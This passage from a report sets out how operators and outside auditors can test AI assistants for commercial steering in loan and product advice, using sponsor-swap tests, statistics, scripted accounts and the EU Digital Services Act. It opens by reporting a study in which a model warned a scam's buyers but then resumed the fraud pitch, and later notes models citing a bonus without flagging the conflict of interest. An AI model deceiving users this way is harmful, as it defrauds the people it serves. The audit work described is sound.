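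A November study of fraud, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), hints at what can happen after a warning. The researchers told models to run a marketplace scam by offering free furniture and asking the buyer to pay a delivery fee. A Grok model refused in all 120 conversations. A Muse model dropped the role in 59 conversations to give the buyer safety advice, but in four of them it went back to the pitch in its next message, and three of those buyers paid. A test that stopped at the warning would have counted all 59 conversations as successes.

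### A sponsor-swap test for the loan assistant

A sponsor-swap test changes only which option is sponsored and measures how the recommendations change. The version below adds a condition with no sponsor and varies how risky the request is. Suppose the budgeting service wants to test its assistant before adding the cash-advance partner.

1. Write 20 loan requests in the words that real users might choose. Ten should carry little risk, such as a question about a personal loan at 20% a year that the user can comfortably repay. The other ten should carry a high risk, such as a payday loan to repay an earlier payday loan.
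2. Run every request under three conditions: with the app as the partner, with the credit union as the partner, and with no partner.
3. Repeat each request 20 times per condition, in new conversations and in random order, with the same model version and settings. This gives 400 trials per condition. Let each conversation run for several turns.
4. Have a judge that cannot see the condition label whether the assistant warned, whether it redirected, which options it named and in what order, and what it asked. People should label a sample of at least 100 replies to check the judge.
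5. Calculate the trigger effect and the destination effect, separately for low-risk and high-risk requests.

The test needs both the swap and the condition with no partner. Suppose the assistant redirects 60% of borrowers when it has no partner and 80% when it has one, whichever lender that is. Swapping the app for the credit union would leave the rate at 80% and show no trigger effect. The swap helps test whether the effect depends on which lender is the partner. If the app gains when it is the partner but the credit union doesn't, the assistant may be responding to something about the app besides the deal.

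For the no-partner condition, the operator should remove together everything that came with the deal, including a restricted catalogue or a commission in the ranking score. Removing one cause at a time can hide the combined effect, as in the Google Shopping case. If the operator finds an influence in the full test, they can restore the parts one by one to identify its source.

Testers should score what the assistant recommends separately from how it explains itself. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that, across eight models, changing only prestige details, such as where a paper appeared, changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Telling the models to avoid this bias reduced their mentions of prestige faster than it reduced the influence of prestige on their choices. An assistant might likewise stop praising a commercial partner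 but keep recommending it.

A model that mentions the money may still not treat it as a conflict of interest. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) includes a case in which a chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if a research programme ended. Models in that study could openly cite such a bonus as a business reason for their advice.

### Working out the result

Suppose the assistant names the app in 116 of 400 trials with the app as the partner and in 80 of 400 with no partner. The rates are 29% and 20%, a difference of 9 percentage points. Chance alone produces some difference between two sets of trials, so the tester also needs a 95% interval:

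(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of trials. With rates of 0.29 and 0.20 and 400 trials per condition, the difference is 9 percentage points plus or minus about 6, or roughly 3 to 15. The partnership very probably increases mentions of the app, but the size of the increase is uncertain. With only 100 trials per condition, the same rates would give an interval from about −3 to 21, which includes zero.

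At the sign-up rate and $40 fee in the earlier register, 9 extra mentions per hundred conversations would bring in $90,000 a month for an operator with 100,000 conversations a month. Even the low end of the interval would bring in about $30,000.

The total does not show whether the assistant is warning more people or sending more of them to the app. Suppose it redirected the borrower in 290 of the 400 trials with the partner and in 250 of those without, and named the app only when it redirected them.

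| Measure | With the app as partner | No partner | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| App named, all trials | 116 of 400 (29%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 9 points (3 to 15) |
| Redirected the borrower (trigger effect) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 10 points (4 to 16) |
| App named, among redirections (destination effect) | 116 of 290 (40%) | 80 of 250 (32%) | 8 points (0 to 16) |

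The trigger effect is clear, but the destination effect could be close to zero. An operator that checked only which lenders the assistant recommends might miss the 10 extra warnings per hundred borrowers that the partner was causing.

These intervals treat all 400 trials as independent, but they are not fully independent because the 20 runs of each request resemble each other. A more careful tester would calculate the difference for each of the 20 requests and base the interval on how much those differences vary. Adding new wordings usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

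The risk levels matter because the partnership can change which borrowers the assistant redirects. Suppose that, with or without the partner, the assistant names the app in 10% of its redirections for high-risk requests and 40% for low-risk ones. It always redirects all 100 high-risk borrowers, but it redirects 10 of 100 low-risk borrowers without the partner and 60 with it. The app's overall share of redirections then rises from 13% to 21%, entirely because the assistant redirects more low-risk borrowers. Calculating the destination effect at each risk level shows that the assistant's choice of destination has not changed.

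It also shows whether the extra warnings are needed. If they go to people asking about affordable loans, the operator should remove whatever caused them. If they go to people about to take out another payday loan, the old assistant may have been warning too rarely, and the operator should set a better threshold on safety grounds and apply it with or without a partner.

The operator should decide before the test how large an influence it will accept, and release the assistant only if the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. Passing the assistant whenever the result is not statistically significant would make small tests easier to pass. Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points and the assistant names the app in 20% of 400 trials per condition, with no difference between conditions. The interval would still extend about 5.5 points either way, so the test would be too small to show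 that the influence is within the limit. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 3,100 trials per condition.

### What changing the prompt cannot reveal

A sponsor-swap test subtracts the baseline, so it misses any preference already in the baseline. If training has taught the model to favour the app, the assistant will name it often under every condition, and the difference between conditions could be zero.

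Such preferences can be very strong. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three models on lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models never chose an invented brand. Nobody had paid for this, and preferring a familiar name can be reasonable when nothing else differs. But a well-known cash-advance company could have the same advantage over a small credit union, and a swap test would not detect it.

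A tester can look for a trained preference by swapping the products' details instead of the sponsor. In half the trials, the app and the credit union trade prices and terms but keep their names. If the assistant keeps recommending the app when it has the worse terms, it is responding to the name. This test won't show whether money was behind the preference. An operator that trained the model further on its own data can compare the model before and after that training, and check whether the data included completed sign-ups.

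The model's maker is a special case because an operator cannot remove the maker's commercial interest for a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes asking a model forecasting questions that involve its maker and using a second model to check whether the answer discloses the conflict of interest. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour their own makers when users ask which AI model to use. An operator can run a rougher check by asking models from several companies the same question and seeing whether each one favours its own maker.

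Prompt tests also miss influence that comes from outside the model. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) presents a benchmark of 19 persuasive techniques found in product-comparison articles. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, changed their product rankings in response to these techniques. Testing an assistant without web search would not expose it to such articles, and testing it on a fixed set of pages would not cover what sellers publish later. Neither test would cover a tool whose provider starts ranking lenders by commission after the test.

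Most studies of product recommendations test models through programming interfaces, using questions that researchers wrote, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out. The public product may add its own system prompt, memory of earlier chats and search results. An operator can include its own versions of these in the test, but an outsider usually has to test the finished product.

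## Auditing a live assistant from outside

An operator can test its assistant with and without a commercial partner because it controls the system prompt and the catalogue. Regulators, journalists and researchers see only the finished product, with any deals already built in, so they have no baseline. Answers also vary between runs and between users, so one odd recommendation is weak evidence. The consumer product can also behave differently from the application programming interface (API), which lets software send a model thousands of questions.

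### The lesson of early search audits

Search engine auditors had the same baseline problem. In *Measuring Bias in "Organic" Web Search* (2011), Benjamin Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood used competing search engines as a substitute. They ran 32 searches on several engines and counted links to each company's own services. Every engine linked to its own company's services more often than the other engines did. Google linked to Google's services more than three times as often as its competitors did, even without counting special results such as maps and images.

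Joshua Wright, a legal scholar who doubted the case for regulating search, replied later that year in *Defining and Measuring Search Bias*. He extended the comparison to 1,000 random searches. In 6.7% of them, only Google's first page linked to Google content, and in 14.3%, only Bing's linked to Microsoft content. Wright also argued that such differences could reflect competition between engines and did not show that anyone was worse off. Edelman had consulted for Microsoft, and Google had given money to the centre that published Wright's paper.

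Wright correctly argued that a difference between two engines' results does not show which engine is biased. If Google links to Google Maps more often than Bing does, Google may be promoting its own product, Bing may be holding back a competitor's, or Google's users may like Google Maps. Edelman and Lockwood had partly anticipated this problem by looking at clicks. For some searches, a competitor's link got more clicks than the engine's own service listed above it. Since people tend to click the first result, this is much better evidence than a difference between engines that the order did not suit users.

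Suppose the budgeting service's assistant names the cash-advance app in 40% of its replies to borrowers, and three other assistants each name it in 10%. The referral fee could explain the gap, but so could better data about the app. The auditor would have a stronger case for steering if the gap opened when the referral deal began, or if the assistant kept naming the app to borrowers who said that cost mattered most to them and that they could wait a week.

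### Scripted accounts

A scripted-account audit is the closest an outsider can get to an experiment. Software or a researcher poses as users who differ in one respect and records what each of them sees.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, audited TikTok with three pairs of accounts. Each pair had the same interests, but one account posed as a minor and the other as an adult. Over ten days the accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising. EU law forbids targeting ads at minors by their interests, and ads bought through TikTok's own system showed no sign of this. Influencers' paid posts and brands' own promotional posts did, most strongly when they were unlabelled. An auditor who counted only the official ads would have missed this targeting, just as someone who records only the labelled ads below an assistant's replies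 would miss a paid recommendation inside them.

Audits also need to control for timing. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) compared the TikTok ads that low-income and high-income users see. The researchers ran more than a dozen devices at once so that any change in an advertiser's campaign would reach all the accounts together. An auditor of loan advice could test two borrower profiles at the same time, one who cannot pay the rent due on Friday and one with savings.

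The auditor also has to use accounts that can receive ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users on its Plus, Pro and Business plans, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It identifies those accounts partly by predicting the user's age. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that API users also saw no ads in the early US test. An audit through the API or a paid account could therefore find no ads even while free users were seeing many. Scripts should not click on any ads they find, because the advertiser may have to pay several dollars for each click.

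Comparing an assistant's answers to two invented borrowers can show that it treats poorer people differently, but not what it would have told either one without the deal, since both are talking to the version that includes it. To estimate this, the auditor needs a change that reached some users and not others. The launch of ads in 31 European countries in August 2026 was one such change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's mentions of an advertiser rose from 20% to 32% of replies in countries where ads began, and from 20% to 27% in countries where they did not. A new model or a popular new product could explain the 7-point rise that both groups share. The other 5 points would be evidence against answer independence, provided nothing else changed in only one group of countries. This comparison requires answers collected before the launch, so auditors benefit from starting early.

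### An audit of product recommendations

In September 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reported an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers took 117 questions about physical products from real chat logs, such as which phone to buy. They put each question three times to the public version of each service and to the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs. Every chatbot session ran logged out in a fresh browser profile, from a home internet connection in the Netherlands. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. Most of the failures were Google searches that returned no usable AI Overview.

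| Public service | Stated a preference in the first person | Called a product the best | Average product overlap between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79% | 73% | 18% |
| Gemini | 7% | 43% | 29% |
| AI Overviews | 2% | 48% | 42% |

The overlap is the number of products that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. If two ChatGPT answers each name five phones, an overlap of 18% means they share only one or two. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the software counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question differed from each other about as much as from AI Overviews' answers.

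ChatGPT thus had the most definite tone but gave the least consistent recommendations. A shopper who reads "my pick" can't tell that the next person to ask may get a different one. So a screenshot of the assistant recommending a partner's app shows an auditor only that this can happen.

The audit also tested whether an API can stand in for the public product. The researchers sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the public version had answered. On average, ChatGPT's two versions shared only 12.0% of the websites they cited, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. Part of this gap is ordinary variation, since asking the public version the same question again produced an overlap of only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The APIs still differed by more than this variation would explain, and the differences followed a pattern. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers more often and technology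 publishers less often than the public version did.

These results don't show that the API recommends different products, because the researchers compared products only across the public services and compared the APIs on their sources. They also could not confirm that both versions of ChatGPT used the same model. But on other tasks, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also found that chatbots scored systematically lower than the corresponding APIs on identical prompts, and that adjusting for known differences did not reliably close the gap. An API test is therefore an inexpensive way to look for suspicious patterns, which the auditor should then confirm in the public product.

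The researchers estimated how noisy the answers are, which an auditor needs to know when deciding how many to collect. They did not measure commercial steering. They did not know who had paid whom, and they left out financial products.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant's recommendations of one brand rose from 30% to 40% after a deal. The usual standard is a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. The number of answers needed in each condition, here before and after the deal, is

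n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The result is about 356 answers before the deal and 356 after it. A rise to only 35% would take nearly 1,400 each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Comparing countries with and without ads, as in the earlier example, needs about twice as many answers in each group, since it subtracts one uncertain difference from another.

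The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Answers from one account usually are not. The assistant may remember earlier chats, and the company may have placed the account in an experiment, so that every answer comes from the same trial version. If each account supplies m answers and ρ is the correlation between them, then

effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With an invented but modest correlation of 0.2, the same 356 answers are worth very different amounts:

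| Accounts | Answers from each | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 356 | 1 | 356 |
| 89 | 4 | 223 |
| 4 | 89 | 19 |
| 1 | 356 | 5 |

When answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.2, one account can't provide more evidence than 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 independent answers, however many questions it asks. An auditor with four accounts can therefore collect 10,000 replies and still have too little evidence to detect a 10-point rise. The TikTok audit has this weakness because its 7,095 videos came from six accounts. The audit of product recommendations reduced the problem by using a new session each time, but its questions were each asked three times, and the repeated answers are also correlated.

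### Donated conversations

Auditors who invent borrowers have to guess what real borrowers ask. To see real conversations, researchers can ask users to donate them. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers recruited ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, participants exported their whole ChatGPT history and uploaded it to the researchers.

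Full conversation histories show how people really describe a problem and what information the assistant already had about them. Unlike scripted accounts, they can also include conversations from before a company signed a partner or introduced ads, which are an outsider's closest substitute for the missing baseline. The assistant's model will usually have changed since then too, so the auditor should check whether its advice on unrelated subjects shifted at the same time.

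The donors are a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit and willing to share their chats for money. People who are ashamed of a debt may not be among them, and few donors will have asked about payday loans. An auditor should also test whether the export includes the ads and product cards shown on the screen, because a text-only export would leave out any paid cards.

Logs also seldom show what the user did next. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which someone wanted help buying something. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and none recorded a decision to buy or to give up. Tannenbaum's employer, Aiso, sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, and an AI assistant labelled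 the conversations without human checks. The figures therefore deserve little weight, but the record does lack outcomes. A log that shows the assistant sending a borrower to the cash-advance app will rarely show whether the borrower took the advance.

### Panels and ad counts

A panel follows the same people over time, usually through software that records the websites they visit. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used browsing data from 45,386 households, of which 9,481 visited ChatGPT over ten months. Such data can show whether people visit a lender's website after using an assistant, which donated conversations usually cannot. But browsing records do not normally include what the assistant said, so an auditor could not tell whether it had recommended the lender or warned against it.

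Even large panels have too few people to study a narrow question. If one in 200 of those ChatGPT households asked about a payday loan, the auditor would have 47 households to study. Combining the methods helps. An auditor could ask panel members to donate their loan conversations, then match each reply with the sites they visited afterwards.

Other researchers have counted ads. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) describe a large-scale analysis they wrote with Encarnación, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. According to the summary in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ads were most likely to accompany requests for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of those sessions. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported a much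 higher figure in September for US desktop users.

Advertising on ChatGPT was growing quickly, so both figures may be right for their dates and subjects. They also count different things, which can change the ad rate. In the household panel, 263,008 ChatGPT conversations were split into 409,133 sessions because people returned to old conversations after a break. If ads appeared in 10% of those sessions, each in a different conversation, they would have appeared in 15.6% of conversations.

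Auditors can count ads to test a company's promises about where its ads appear. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. Auditors could measure how often ads appear in them anyway by running scripted conversations as borrowers in hardship, or by examining chats that users donate. Ad counts can't show whether advertising influences the assistant's answers, because an ad can appear below a reply that it did not influence.

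### What the Digital Services Act offers an auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders rights to some information that they could not collect themselves. Its heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, so the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has four months from notification, until January 2027, to meet the extra duties. As of early December 2026, the duties that matter most to an auditor therefore do not yet apply to ChatGPT.

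It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the EU's designation covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) reads it as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They add that OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which may include the chat function. The difference matters for borrowers because ChatGPT can warn about payday loans and name an alternative without searching the web.

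| What the Act provides | What an auditor could learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public ad repository | Which lenders advertise, whom they target and how many people they reach | Payments that do not count as advertising |
| Risk assessments | How OpenAI judges the risks of its design, including its ad system | Any risk the company overlooks |
| Independent audits | Whether an outside firm finds that OpenAI meets its duties | A test of particular recommendations, unless the firm chooses to run one |
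| Data for vetted researchers | Internal data relevant to a systemic risk | Data the company never recorded |
| Publicly accessible data, for a wider group of researchers | Whatever ChatGPT's interface makes public | Other people's private conversations |

The repository depends on a narrow definition of advertising. Solarova and colleagues explain that the Act treats something as an advertisement only if the service is paid specifically to promote it. That would exclude a company's promotion of its own products, because nobody pays for it. It would probably also exclude the affiliate links that Pouryousef and colleagues found inside tools, because the commission goes to the tool's provider.

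Vetted researchers have the most useful right, since they can request data that users never see. They apply through a national regulator and must show that their work concerns a systemic risk, a category that includes risks to consumer protection. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. A study of whether ads change ChatGPT's safety warnings could plausibly qualify. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if the data would expose trade secrets, and OpenAI might well make that argument about its ranking rules.

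The independent audits will take longer. The first platforms received this status in April 2023 and published their audits in November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

None of these rights applies to the budgeting service, because it has far too few users. Even if the service builds its assistant on an OpenAI model, ChatGPT's designation does not extend to that assistant, so the auditor still has to rely on scripted accounts and donated chats.

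### What companies would still have to provide

Three things would let an outsider measure commercial steering directly, and companies could supply all of them without publishing anyone's conversations.

**A sponsorship log** would be an extract from the company's register of interests, with the start and end dates of each deal. The dates matter most, because an auditor needs them to choose which weeks to compare. The company could disclose the size of each fee to the auditor but not to the public.

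The company would keep a **redirection log** that records, for each kind of request, how often the assistant warned the user, which options it considered and which it named. The log has to include conversations in which the assistant gave no warning. Without them, an auditor could see where redirected borrowers went but could not calculate the trigger effect. Weekly totals would be enough, with small groups merged so that nobody could identify a borrower.

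A version without commercial inputs would be the live product with everything that came with a commercial deal removed, as in the no-partner condition of the operator's own pre-release test. The auditor could then send the same questions to both versions.

A company could cheat by giving the auditor a pair of versions cleaned up for the audit. To guard against this, the auditor can send the same questions from ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are the auditor's. If the cash-advance app comes up in 29% of those conversations but in only 20% of conversations with the supposedly commercial version, the company has not handed over the product that borrowers are using.
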